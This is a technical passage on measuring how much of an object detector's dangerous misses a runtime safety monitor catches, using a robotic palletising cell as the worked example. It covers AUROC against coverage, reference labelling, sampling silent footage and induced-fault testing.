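They also ran every monitor, with its threshold unchanged, on six kinds of image unlike the training photographs: cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather. Recognising an unfamiliar style is useful when the style itself makes the detector fail, and some OOD methods came closer to the trained monitor on these images. Average AUROC for misses rose to 66.2% for ViM and 68.9% for KNN but stayed at 52.4% for GRAM, compared with 80.3% for the trained monitor. On sketches, ViM had a person recall of 34.1% against the trained monitor's 29.5%, and KNN narrowly beat the trained monitor on handmade objects.

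None of the monitors made the detector dependable on these images. Even with the best monitor, the detector missed on average about two thirds of the people in accepted images. The paper's conclusion gives a person recall of 85% "on both ID data and novel visual domains", but its results show 34.2% on the novel domains. The detector did much better in bad weather, which is probably the most relevant of the six domains for a machine outdoors. There, the trained monitor raised person recall from 66.1% to 71.4%.

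### Equal AUROC, unequal coverage

Replacing unusual images with real misses fixes only one of the two problems. Two monitors could both have an AUROC of 0.75 for dangerous misses.

Monitor A scores half of the misses above every normal frame, and its scores for the other half have the same distribution as its scores for normal frames. A miss from the first group always outranks a normal frame, and a miss from the second group does so half the time, so the AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

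Monitor B's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for normal frames and one for misses. If the centres are *d* standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)  and  coverage = Φ(d − z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the threshold, in standard deviations above the average normal frame. An AUROC of 0.75 requires *d* = 0.954. For false trips on 1% of normal frames, *z* is 2.326, and coverage is Φ(−1.372), or 8.5%.

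| False-trip rate, per normal frame | Coverage of A | Coverage of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 55% | 37% |
| 50% | 75% | 83% |

At a false-trip rate of 1% per frame, monitor A would catch about 61 of 120 misses and monitor B about 10. B catches more misses than A only when more than a quarter of normal frames trigger an alarm, which would stop the robot too often for it to be useful.

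Even a 1% false-trip rate is high. A camera running at 15 frames a second delivers 54,000 frames an hour, so a 1% rate would produce about 540 false alarms an hour. Many of those would run together into a single stop, but a production cell probably has to work well below that rate. AUROC mostly reflects the monitor's performance at higher false-trip rates, which the cell will never use. Rates from 0 to 1% cover only a hundredth of the curve's horizontal axis, so performance there can change AUROC by at most 0.01.

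A very high AUROC does guarantee something. If coverage at a false-trip rate *f* is *c*, the curve can't rise above *c* anywhere to the left of *f*, so the area above it is at least f × (1 − c). Rearranging gives

coverage at f ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/f

An AUROC of 0.999 therefore guarantees at least 90% coverage at a false-trip rate of 1% per frame. Zimmermann and colleagues had an AUROC of 92.9% and used a false-trip rate of 5%. Those values give a negative lower bound on coverage, so their AUROC on its own guarantees no coverage at that threshold.

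Published monitors show the same effect. The lidar monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues looks for missed road users, and its best version has an AUROC of 0.704. That version raises false alarms on 24% of normal frames when it catches 50% of the frames with a miss, on 64% when it catches 90%, and on 76% when it catches 95%. A version that uses four frames had a higher AUROC than one that uses a single frame (0.692 against 0.679), but at 95% recall both raised false alarms on about 83% of normal frames. Using eight frames instead of four barely changed AUROC (0.697) but cut those false alarms to 77%.

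In surveillance video, *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) found that catching 90% of anomalous frames meant a median of about 31,900 false alarms an hour across all its tests, and about 26,400 even when training and test video came from the same dataset. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring agents trained by trial and error, lists the monitor with the best AUROC separately from the one with the fewest false alarms at 95% recall, and advises against choosing a monitor on AUROC alone.

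### Converting other published scores

Some papers report measures that contain coverage in another form. Person recall among accepted images is one. In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, the detector alone misses 35.7% of all people, and in accepted images it misses 15.5%. Let *a* be the share of all people who appear in accepted images. The uncaught misses are then 15.5% of *a*, and

coverage = 1 − a × 15.5/35.7

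The paper doesn't report *a*, but its other figures show that *a* can be at most 64.3/84.5, or 0.76. It can't be 0.9, for example, because finding 84.5% of nine tenths of the people would mean finding 76% of everybody, and the detector finds only 64.3%. Coverage must therefore be at least 67%, and it is 74% if *a* is 0.6. Zimmermann and colleagues state a 56.6% reduction in missed people, which is what the formula gives for *a* = 1, so they have understated their result, at least as a share of all missed people. The same calculation gives a minimum coverage of 22% for the bad-weather images.

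This coverage is still counted per person in single photographs, with no danger zone and no deadline for the alarm. The monitor also raises false alarms on 5% of the images where the detector missed no one, which would be far too many for a live camera.

Another measure, "FPR@95", has two opposite meanings. In the survey of CLIP-like models, it is the share of OOD images that the monitor wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ordinary images. An FPR@95 of 30% then means that the monitor flags 70% of OOD images, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Yatbaz and colleagues fix the share of errors caught at 95% and report the false-alarm rate, so 30% means false alarms on 30% of normal frames. Only the second definition can give coverage directly, and only if the errors it counts are dangerous misses.

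The most convertible scores are the safety gain (SG) and residual hazard (RH) of Guerin and colleagues, together with their third score, availability cost (AC). Dario and colleagues use a simplified form in which each is a share of all test images. SG counts the detector's errors that raise an alarm, RH counts those that don't, and AC counts the images on which the monitor raises an alarm although the detector is right. As in the palletising cell, SG/(SG + RH) is the share of errors caught, which is coverage if the errors are dangerous misses. AC gives the other half of the operating point:

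false-alarm rate per correct image = AC/(1 − SG − RH)

Comparing the share of errors a monitor catches with the share of correct images it flags is a quick check, because the two shares are the same for a monitor that raises alarms at random.

| Monitor | SG | RH | AC | Errors caught | Correct images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario and colleagues: image statistics (OOD) | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
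| Dario and colleagues: detector activations | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| Dario and colleagues: both, plus a flight-position check | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |
| Guerin and colleagues: separate image encoder | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 | 57% | 45% |
| Guerin and colleagues: classifier's own features | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 23% | 23% |

The rows from Dario and colleagues are for a runway detector on its normal test images, and their errors include falsely reported runways. The other two rows are for a CIFAR10 classifier on images with altered brightness. By this check, the OOD monitor for runways was barely better than random alarms, and the monitor using the classifier's own features was no better than random. Neither result is obvious from SG, RH and AC.

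A monitor with a low availability cost can also have very low coverage. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* recommends a monitor based on fuzzy rules, which had an availability cost of 0.014, compared with 0.236 for a random monitor. Its safety gain was 0.0175 and its residual hazard was 0.397, so it caught about 4% of the images with a missed object. The random monitor caught about 51%. These percentages are approximate because the sum of safety gain and residual hazard should be the same for all monitors of the same detector on the same images, but it ranges from 0.40 to 0.47 in the paper's results.

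Even a correctly converted coverage figure depends on whether the study counted images or drives. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulated drives in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while smoke, noise or another fault degraded the image. Safety gain was 0.187 and residual hazard 0.060 when counted by image, so the monitor caught 76% of the detector's errors. However, it prevented only half of the accidents when the results were counted by drive. Availability cost was 0.065 by image and 0.80 by drive, because one false alarm ended the drive.

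### What OOD tests remain good for

An OOD test does show whether a monitor reacts when the camera or the lighting fails. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of image corruption to their runway images at three strengths. Under the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images. The monitor that uses the detector's activations caught only 6% of those errors. The OOD monitor flagged every image, including those the detector got right, so its 100% coverage there does not show that it can tell errors from correct outputs. Stopping for every frame is still sensible when the images are that bad, and Dario and colleagues consider the lost availability acceptable because such conditions are rare.

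However, we can't assume that the monitor will work for every fault. With medium-strength frosted-glass blur, the same OOD monitor caught 16% of the errors and flagged 22% of the correct images, which is worse than chance. The cell's engineers would benefit from testing each foreseeable fault separately, by fogging the lens, switching off lamps and knocking the camera out of focus, and reporting for each one whether the monitor stopped the robot.

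OOD methods also need no examples of misses, so a new installation can run one before anyone has recorded a miss. Measuring coverage does require examples of misses, but researchers can reuse the unusual images for it. Guérin and colleagues recommend including these images in tests of error detection, with each one labelled by whether the network fails on it.

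## Collecting and labelling misses that occur on their own

The engineers of the palletising cell needed a reference record of where people really were to find its 120 dangerous misses, because neither the detector's output nor the monitor's log contains any sign of an uncaught miss. All 120 are natural misses, which arise in ordinary operation without anyone provoking them, and such misses take a long time to collect. The cell needed 10,000 encounters to produce 120, and a detector that missed people a tenth as often would need 100,000. (Induced misses, which engineers provoke on purpose, can make up part of the shortage.)

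No reference record is perfect. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) distinguishes ground truth, which describes the world without error, from a reference, which only has to be closer to the truth than the system under test. Gaps in a reference distort measured coverage if they affect caught and uncaught misses at different rates. Suppose the cell's record had overlooked one miss in six at random, 17 of the 102 caught and 3 of the 18 uncaught. Coverage would still be 85% (85/100), although the miss rate would appear to be 1.0% instead of 1.2%. If the record had instead overlooked 9 of the 18 uncaught misses and none of the others, coverage would appear to be 92% (102/111). The engineers therefore need a record whose gaps are unrelated to which misses the monitor catches.

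### Four kinds of reference record

**Human annotation.** The most common record comes from people who mark everyone in the camera's footage, but they can overlook people. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had experts search images from four widely used datasets for unlabelled objects. The original annotators had missed between 11% of visible objects in Cityscapes and 42% in KITTI, which contains street scenes filmed from a car. After a careful second annotation, in which several people in turn added what earlier ones had overlooked, 4% to 12% were still missing.

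These figures include tiny objects and areas that KITTI's annotators had deliberately skipped, so they probably overstate the problem for a worker a few metres from the camera. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall that most annotators agreed on, the missing boxes amounted to only 2% to 7% of the original labels. But many of the missing objects were half hidden or in a crowd, where detectors also tend to miss people. Annotators can't see someone completely hidden behind a stack of pallets either, but with video, an annotator who sees a worker walk behind the stack and come out the other side can fill in the frames between.

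Thorough annotation is slow. For their most careful labels of pedestrians in KITTI, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (*From Label Error Detection to Correction*, 2025) needed about 104 seconds of human work to draw each box and another 125 seconds to check what it contained. In a sample of 200 images, these labels left out only about 0.5% of pedestrians. The cell's engineers can save much of this work because they don't need a box in every frame, only the times when a person enters and leaves and the person's position whenever the detector has lost them.

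A second sensor can record people whom the camera can't see if it has a different viewpoint. The 2021 review points out that reference sensors on the same vehicle as the system under test have trouble detecting the same hidden road users. An overhead sensor avoids most of this problem, but other things can block its view, such as a crane or the robot arm in a factory. Kurzidem and colleagues mounted three cameras on the ceiling around their robot arm, each recording colour and depth from a different angle, so that a person hidden from one would usually be visible to another.

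A second sensor's clock and coordinates must also match the camera's. At the walking speed of 1.6 m/s that Kurzidem and colleagues assume, a clock error of half a second puts a worker 80 cm from their true position, which is enough to create a miss that never happened. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (Taiwo and Ekechi, 2026) checked the alignment of five pedestrian recordings by projecting the annotated positions back onto the video, and had to discard two.

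A worn tag reports its wearer's position whether or not a camera can see them, so it doesn't share the detector's visual blind spots. Taiwo and Ekechi describe motion capture with markers as the usual reference for research on markerless tracking. However, a tag can't record people who aren't wearing one, such as visitors, cleaners and staff who forget theirs, and the detector may well be worst at recognising these people. Bulky equipment also changes how the wearer looks. The 2021 review raises this problem for satellite receivers worn as backpacks, which also lose accuracy near buildings. In the cell, small tags on the regular crew would be most useful for checking how many people the human annotators overlook.

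A larger detector can process the recording offline, using later frames as well as earlier ones, and people then check its proposals. This takes little human effort, but it misses anyone the detector does not propose. In the KITTI study, Penquitt and colleagues knew of 330 pedestrians whose original labels were missing or badly placed. YOLOX's proposals covered at most 186 of them, and Cascade R-CNN's at most 260. Even perfect checking would have left at least 44% of the errors unfound with YOLOX and 21% with Cascade R-CNN. Under looser criteria, the unfound share rose to as much as 66%.

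An offline detector trained on images similar to those used for the cell's own detector will probably miss the same crouching worker, and the comparison will then record an empty floor. If the monitor also uses the same kind of features, the misses left out of the count will be mostly ones it failed to catch, so measured coverage will be too high. Voting among several sensors, which the 2021 review also discusses, has a similar weakness. If two cameras miss a person and a lidar finds them, a majority vote counts the lidar as wrong.

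People who check proposals may also be too ready to accept them. Penquitt and colleagues found that annotators who were shown a suggested class chose it more often than annotators who saw no suggestion, by about 17 percentage points for kitchen objects. They found no such effect for KITTI's street scenes. A suggestion probably has little influence when a worker is in plain view, but it might affect how annotators label a dark shape behind a pallet.

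### Doing without a reference

Even without a reference record, researchers can estimate how many failures a system reports. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, studied the dashboard symbol that tells a driver whether a car's lane-keeping system can see the lane markings. They compared it with the confidence of a separate camera system and with the driver's steering. Their latent-class model treats each second of driving as having an unobserved state, degraded or not, and estimates how often each signal is right from the pattern of agreement among them. They estimated that the symbol reported 47% of degraded seconds (95% interval 34% to 62%).

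The model assumes that the three signals err independently given the true state. Its estimate of the true state closely followed the separate camera, and using that camera as the reference would have given 45%. In the palletising cell, a detector, a monitor and a motion sensor that share one camera would all miss a worker behind the pallets, and the model would treat their agreement as evidence that nobody was there. It seems safer to use this method to check a reference record than to replace one.

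### Checking only the alarms

Engineers who save on annotation by reviewing only the footage in which the monitor raised an alarm will find none of the misses it failed to catch. In the cell, they would have found the 102 caught misses but not the 18 uncaught ones, and calculated a coverage of 102/102, or 100%. Any monitor that catches at least one miss would score 100% this way. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, which arises when doctors order the definitive examination only for patients whose first test was positive. A recorder that saves clips only around alarms has the same effect, and engineers can't correct it later because the other footage no longer exists.

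Reviewing alarms shows what share of them are justified, but that share can be very different from coverage. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, simulated a keyword filter for toxic comments. Toxic comments made up 58% of those the filter removed, but it caught only 33% of all toxic comments and missed about 67,000.

The remedy is to label a random sample of the silent footage. Take a recording of 1,000,000 frames from another machine, and for simplicity count misses by frame. The monitor flags 10,000 frames, and a full review of these finds 90 misses, so apparent coverage is 90/90, or 100%. The engineers then label a random 1% of the 990,000 silent frames and find one more miss. Each labelled frame stands for 100 silent ones, so they estimate 100 uncaught misses:

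coverage = 90/(90 + 100) = 47%

Finding only one miss leaves the coverage estimate very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the average number of misses in a sample of this size runs from 0.025 to 5.57, which corresponds to about 3 to 557 uncaught misses in the silent footage. Coverage could therefore be as low as 90/647 (14%) or as high as 90/93 (97%). Wei and colleagues convert their intervals the same way, by putting the highest and lowest plausible numbers of overlooked items into the formula.

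Finding no misses in the sample would not have established 100% coverage, because at 95% confidence there could still have been up to about 300 uncaught misses, and coverage could have been as low as 23%. Labelling ten times as many frames and finding 10 misses would give the same estimate of 47% with a narrower interval, from 33% to 65%.

These intervals assume that the misses are scattered independently through the recording. In real video, 100 uncaught frames could all show one worker who knelt beside a pallet for seven seconds. For a claim about encounters, it is better to sample blocks of time, such as whole minutes, and count each miss in the block where it begins. If the recording is short, it may be simplest to watch all of it instead of sampling. At 15 frames a second, 1,000,000 frames is less than 19 hours of video, which one person could watch in half a week.

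### Labelling more of the suspicious footage

A uniform sample of silent footage consists almost entirely of empty floor and people whom the detector has found. The engineers can use their time better if another signal, such as motion where the detector reports nobody, shows which silent frames are suspicious. Stratified sampling divides the footage into groups and samples each at its own rate. Importance sampling gives every frame its own chance of selection, based on a score. In both cases, the estimate has to correct for the unequal chances:

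coverage = Σ(aᵢyᵢ/πᵢ) ÷ Σ(yᵢ/πᵢ)

Both sums run over the labelled frames. *yᵢ* is 1 if frame *i* contains a miss and 0 if not, *aᵢ* is 1 if the monitor raised an alarm in time and 0 if not, and *πᵢ* is the probability that the engineers select the frame for labelling. Dividing by *πᵢ* is called inverse-probability weighting. In the example, *π* is 1 for flagged frames and 0.01 for silent ones, which gives 90/(90 + 1/0.01), or 47% again.

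The formula works only if every frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. If the engineers never sample the night shift, its misses can't enter the count, and weighting can't correct for that. If an annotator picks frames that "look interesting", *π* is unknown, so nobody can tell how many other frames each one represents.

Suppose the silent footage really contains 100 misses, and the motion signal marks 19,800 silent frames that include 95 of them. The engineers still label 9,900 frames, but now take half from the marked frames and half from the other 970,200. A marked frame then has a weight of 4 and an unmarked one a weight of 196. The standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, follows from adding up 1/π − 1 over all uncaught misses and taking the square root:

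- uniform sample: √(100 × 99) ≈ 99 misses
- half from the marked frames: √(95 × 3 + 5 × 195) ≈ 35 misses

The engineers would have to label more than seven times as many frames to get the same improvement from a uniform sample. The gain depends on how good the signal is. If the motion signal had marked only 80 of the 100 misses, the standard error would be 64. A poor signal makes the estimate less precise, but Wei and colleagues stress that it doesn't introduce bias, because people still decide what each frame contains. In their simulation, the best stratified designs needed about half as many labels as a uniform sample.

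The monitor's own score is probably a weak signal for finding misses in frames where it raised no alarm, because the score was low in all of those frames, with or without a miss. A signal from another sensor or method is likely to reveal more misses.

A smaller standard error also doesn't guarantee a tighter upper bound on the number of misses. In the stratified sample, the engineers will most likely find no misses among the 4,950 unmarked frames. At 95% confidence, that result still allows for about 590 misses in the unmarked footage, which is no better than the uniform sample. The example assumes that the motion signal marked 95 of the 100 misses, but the engineers wouldn't know this in practice. To rule out a large number of misses in the unmarked footage, they would have to label more of it.

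### What the sampling studies found

The most relevant experiments concern classifiers. *Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) estimates the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for image categories that make up at most 0.1% of a dataset. The method alternates between labelling a batch of images and using the labels to update its estimate of how likely each remaining image is to belong to the category. Among images that the classifier rejected, the chance of selection is proportional to the square root of that likelihood. If the same rule were applied to a monitor, a frame that raised no alarm but was 100 times as likely as another such frame to contain a miss would have 10 times the chance of selection. The method needed as little as a tenth of the labels that competing methods needed to estimate F1 equally accurately.

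They also tested labelling only the highest-scoring images. This did badly in a collection of over a million images because it missed those the classifier had wrongly rejected. Their own method has a milder form of the same problem. To reduce random error, they exclude low-scoring images at first and widen the score range with each batch, accepting a slight bias in return. In a safety case, this bias would tend to hide uncaught misses and inflate coverage. With very few labels, the method's uncertainty estimates were also slightly too low.

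Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined the two approaches by dividing the data into groups and using importance sampling within each. They measured the gain by dividing the mean squared error of uniform sampling by that of the design being compared with it. A value of 2 means the design halves the mean squared error, and a value below 1 means it does worse than uniform sampling.

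| Dataset (labels) | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company data, 0.44% errors (500) | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Company data, 0.44% errors (2,500) | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| MNIST digits, 1% errors (100) | 0.95 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Breast cancer, 2.5% errors (50) | 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Small digits set, 3.8% errors (80) | Not reported | 3.4 | 2.2 |

Importance sampling alone did slightly worse than uniform sampling on the breast cancer data because the scores predicted the errors poorly. If a signal rates a frame containing a miss as harmless, that frame gets a very large weight, and the estimate jumps whenever the sample includes it. Giving every frame a minimum selection probability limits this weight. The combined design is a sensible default for the cell, since it was never worse than uniform sampling in these results. But the study estimated error rates on separate items,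 so the gains may be smaller for consecutive video frames.

### Many machine labels and a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a machine's label for every frame and a small number of human labels to correct the total:

uncaught misses = Σfᵢ + Σ(yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ

Here *fᵢ* is the machine's label, 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The first sum runs over all silent frames and the second only over those that people have labelled. The estimate is unbiased even if the machine is often wrong, because the second sum corrects for its errors on average. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro cite Fisch and colleagues' (2024) stratified version for evaluating language models.

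When misses are rare, the machine has to be extremely accurate before this helps. With a uniform sample, the formula above beats human labels alone only if the machine is wrong in fewer silent frames than contain a miss. In the example, this means fewer than 100 errors in 990,000 frames. Suppose an offline detector finds 95 of the 100 real misses in the silent footage and also reports 55 false ones. It is wrong in 60 frames, which is below that limit.

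| How the engineers use 9,900 human labels | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Uniform sample, no machine labels | 99 misses |
| Uniform sample, with machine labels for every frame | 77 misses |
| All 150 reported frames, and a uniform sample of the rest | 22 misses |

Checking all 150 reported frames is better because it takes very little time and removes the offline detector's 55 false reports. The remaining uncertainty comes from the 5 misses that the offline detector overlooked, and the warning about unmarked footage applies to them too.

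### Label errors that look like misses

If the reference record contains a person who wasn't there, the comparison shows a miss even though the detector was right. The monitor usually raises no alarm in these cases, so the false miss counts as uncaught. Because real misses are rare, even a small rate of these errors can substantially lower measured coverage. If the cell's annotators had wrongly recorded a person in the zone in 0.5% of the 10,000 encounters, they would have added 50 false misses. If the monitor raised no alarm on any of them, coverage would fall from 85% (102/120) to 60% (102/170).

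People should therefore review every apparent miss, which is a manageable number, and check the caught ones as carefully as the uncaught ones. Suppose the monitor caught 102 of 120 apparent misses, or 85%. If engineers re-examine only the 18 uncaught misses and dismiss 5 as label errors, coverage rises to 102/115, or 89%. But if the same share of the 102 caught misses were also label errors, the correct figure would still be 85%.

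The questions engineers ask annotators also affect label quality. Penquitt and colleagues found that asking only "Is it a pedestrian?" produced several hundred new errors in KITTI. They got better labels by asking separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, with eleven annotators answering each question and more for disputed cases, whereas cheap relabelling introduced more errors than it removed. The engineers can report coverage with and without the few cases that remain doubtful.

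Software can't yet replace this second look. Penquitt and colleagues compared several methods for finding label errors automatically, and the best one ranked the detector's unmatched boxes by confidence. On COCO, it found 51% of the errors, and 38% of its suggestions were correct. It also can't find anyone the detector missed.

### Keeping test footage apart from training footage

Some monitors, including the one by Zimmermann and colleagues, learn from examples of misses, so developers want the same rare footage for training and testing. A monitor will probably raise an alarm on a miss it was trained on, or on a near copy of one, but this is little evidence that it will catch a new miss. For example, if a worker kneels for 910 frames and the developers randomly assign 80% of them to training and 20% to testing, about 182 test frames will show the same person in the same pose as 728 training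 frames.

The engineers should therefore keep whole encounters together, and preferably whole days, because lighting, clothing and the arrangement of the pallets change little within a shift. Taiwo and Ekechi set their parameters on the first half of each video and tested on the second half, excluding anyone who had appeared in the first. This left 187 of 390 people in one scene and 78 of 148 in another.

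A factory crew is small, so a strict split by person may leave too few misses to test on. If the same twelve workers will use the cell next year, testing on later days with the same crew is reasonable. Coverage for newcomers then has to be measured separately, on people who don't appear in the training footage. A manufacturer who wants to state one coverage figure for all its customers has to hold out entire sites for testing, and even a thousand misses from two factories would be weak evidence about coverage at a third.

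The 2021 review warns that, even with a good split, developers who evaluate on the same test set several times may tune the system to it without meaning to. If the cell's engineers study the 18 uncaught misses and adjust the monitor until it catches them, those misses have become training data, and the engineers need new footage to measure coverage again.

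## Using induced misses and weighting the kinds of miss

Of the palletising cell's 120 natural misses, 80 involved someone crouching. The engineers could collect about 80 more by recording another 10,000 encounters. Having actors crouch in the cell 1,000 times should yield about the same number, if the detector misses actors as often as it misses real workers.

Engineers used this method, called fault injection, to test safety mechanisms long before detectors were neural networks. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, use it to find weaknesses in a mechanism and to forecast how well it will work in operation. For an unbiased forecast, they advise drawing both the faults and the system's activity at random from those expected in operation. This is hard to do when the faults are missed people, because testers can only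 provoke misses they have thought of, and every way of provoking one changes something the monitor may rely on.

### Four ways to provoke a miss

Staging comes closest to a natural miss. People kneel, bend or stand behind pallets in front of the real camera, and the detector fails on its own. But an actor told to crouch tends to hold still, while a worker who crouches to do a job keeps moving. A monitor that relies on motion will therefore probably do worse in the staged test than in service. The engineers also have to keep the arm still for safety, which removes its motion from the camera image. Encounters in which the detector finds the actor don't count towards coverage. Arlat and colleagues likewise exclude injected faults that never cause an error.

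Image corruption means adding noise, blur, fog or darkness to existing footage. It takes little effort and is repeatable. *AegisBench* (2026), an audit of person detectors for aerial search and rescue, applies nine corruptions at three strengths, and anyone can regenerate the same test images. It found that detection collapsed in low light across different detector designs, and that nothing in the detectors' output warned of the failure.

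Artificial corruption doesn't always resemble real corruption. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Networks that did well on 15 artificial corruptions also tended to do well in real bad weather and at night, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and real night. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.68) than artificial fog did. Even a high correlation only means that the two tests rank networks similarly, and they could still give very different miss rates. Corruption also alters the whole image, so a monitor that checks image statistics can spot the failure unusually easily.

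A simulator can put a person anywhere, even under a moving arm, and it supplies a perfect reference record. But the people are digital models, and the choice of model affects the detector's recall. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, rendered 200 construction scenes several times with the same cameras, lighting and positions. Replacing the human models with a different set, all standing upright, raised a detector's recall by about 17 percentage points. Putting the new models into poses from real footage, such as kneeling and bending, lowered it by about 17 points.

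Simulation can still find real failures. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), researchers took two scenarios in which a simulated car had behaved unsafely and ran them eight times on a test track. Five of the runs were also unsafe, including one that ended in a collision. But in another scenario, the car stayed at least 5.85 m from the pedestrian in simulation and came within 1.94 m on the track. Detectors may also find simulated people more easily than real ones. *Geometry Beats Estimated Depth* (2026), a study of tracking in warehouses, reports much lower recall in real scenes than in synthetic ones.

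Simulation poses an extra problem for monitors that read the detector's activations. In *Quantifying Fidelity*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) compared 2,126 real street images with simulated copies, using networks that steer or that mark lanes and drivable road. They found that a network can give similar outputs for both versions while relying on different parts of the picture. A detector could therefore miss the same person in both versions while its activations trigger the monitor's alarm in only one.

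The easiest way to induce a miss is to delete a detected person's box from the detector's output and see whether the monitor raises an alarm. This can only test monitors that check the boxes. The monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues, for example, uses activations, which the deletion doesn't change, so it would raise alarms on edited frames exactly as often as on the originals.

### A deletion test from 2021

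Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*, built a monitor that checks bounding boxes for consistency. They divided the image into 54 regions and recorded, from the labels of eleven KITTI driving scenes, which kinds of object appear in each region and at what size. The monitor allows an object to vanish at the left or right edge, where it can leave the picture, and reports a lost object if it vanishes anywhere else.

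To test the monitor, the researchers randomly altered the correct labels of other scenes. It flagged 109 of 112 deleted objects, or 97%, and raised 10 false alarms. The consistency check therefore works when a box disappears between frames. The test used no detector, so it doesn't show how the monitor performs on images where a detector really fails. The remaining labels were all correct, and each deleted object had been labelled a moment before. If a detector never finds a worker, no box disappears, and the monitor can't catch the miss. If half of the cell's 120 misses were of that kind, the monitor could catch at most 60 of the 120, whatever its score on deletions.

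Chen and colleagues also ran the monitor on a real detector's output in five scenes and checked its alarms by hand. Of 565 lost-object alarms, 486 were correct. They checked only the alarms, so this result doesn't give the monitor's coverage either.

Editing a perfect list of objects can also distort measured coverage, because the list includes objects that the monitor's sensor can't see. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) shifted the positions of objects in such a list and checked it against lidar. The share of errors caught levelled off at about 90% because the lidar couldn't see some of the objects. They expect better results with a real detector, which presumably wouldn't have listed the hidden objects. For missed people, deleting boxes at random probably overstates coverage instead, because it produces too few misses of hidden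 people, the ones a real detector is most likely to miss.

### Why coverage depends on the mix

Popov and Strigini show why none of these tests automatically gives the coverage a monitor will have in service. Take one particular situation and one particular fault in the component that does the work. If the two together cause a failure, the checker either flags it or doesn't, so coverage for that pair is 1 or 0. Overall coverage is an average over all the pairs that end in failure:

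coverage = Σ(wᵢaᵢ) ÷ Σwᵢ

Here *wᵢ* is the probability that pair *i* occurs, and *aᵢ* is 1 if the checker flags the failure and 0 if not. The same checker can have a different coverage in a test with different weights. In the cell, a team that faithfully restaged only the 18 uncaught misses would measure 0% coverage, and a team that restaged only the 102 caught ones would measure 100%.

Popov and Strigini consider these extremes unlikely. They object that a coverage figure from an artificial setting is useless without an argument about how far it may be from the true figure, and reports of such experiments usually lack one.

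Staging, corruption and simulation induce misses by changing the situations the real detector faces. Testers who delete boxes from its output leave the situations unchanged, but they choose where the misses occur, which in effect replaces the detector with a different one.

Popov and Strigini think the forecast is sound in one case, where engineers place a computer in a particle beam to speed up the bit flips that cosmic rays occasionally cause. If the beam hits the same places with the same mix of particles as cosmic rays do, faults become more frequent, but there is no reason for the proportion that the checker catches to change. This may not hold if the beam is so strong that a second fault arrives before the computer has dealt with the first. Engineers can rule that out by measuring how often faults occur and how long the response takes.

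The equivalent for the cell would be to send more people through it to do ordinary work. This would produce misses faster, with the kinds of miss in roughly their natural proportions, as long as there weren't so many people that they hid one another.

Design faults are the unfavourable case for fault injection. Planting a typical bug in a program leaves all of its original bugs in place, and the checker's chance of catching the planted bug may be unrelated to its chance of catching the others. Popov and Strigini add that even the ranking of products can be wrong, since the best product may do worst with planted bugs. The same could easily happen with monitors. A consistency check would beat an activation-based monitor on deleted boxes, but might well lose to it on natural misses.

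### What induced misses can still measure

Popov and Strigini accept that fault injection is useful for debugging. If the monitor fails to catch a staged miss that could plausibly happen at work, the engineers have found a weakness, however rare the situation is. They can also require the monitor to pass a fixed set of staged misses before they measure anything.

Induced misses can also help measure coverage within a well-defined kind of miss, such as people crouching in good light. The tester no longer has to reproduce the proportions of crouching, hidden and ordinary people, because the tester can estimate those from natural misses. The tester must still assume that the monitor catches the same share of crouching misses in the test as in service.

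Each kind of miss needs to be defined carefully. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* found that detectors more often miss pedestrians who are side-on to the camera, whose legs are together, or who have any joint hidden, so a single "partly hidden" kind may be too broad. Crouching also affects detection beyond making a person look smaller. When Agarwal and colleagues shrank standing figures to the height of the posed ones, the gap in recall between the two fell only from about 29 points to about 18. Testers therefore can't replace crouching people with standing people farther away.

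Within a kind such as crouching, the engineers can follow the advice of Arlat and colleagues and draw places, postures and clothing at random from the crouching encounters in their recording. They should include encounters in which the detector found the person. If actors instead adjust their pose until the detector fails, the misses come faster but may not be typical. Each encounter needs to belong to exactly one kind, so the engineers need a rule for someone who crouches behind a pallet.

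### The weighting rule

A caught miss belongs to one kind, so the caught misses of all kinds add up to the total. Dividing by the number of misses gives

coverage = s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + s₃c₃ + …

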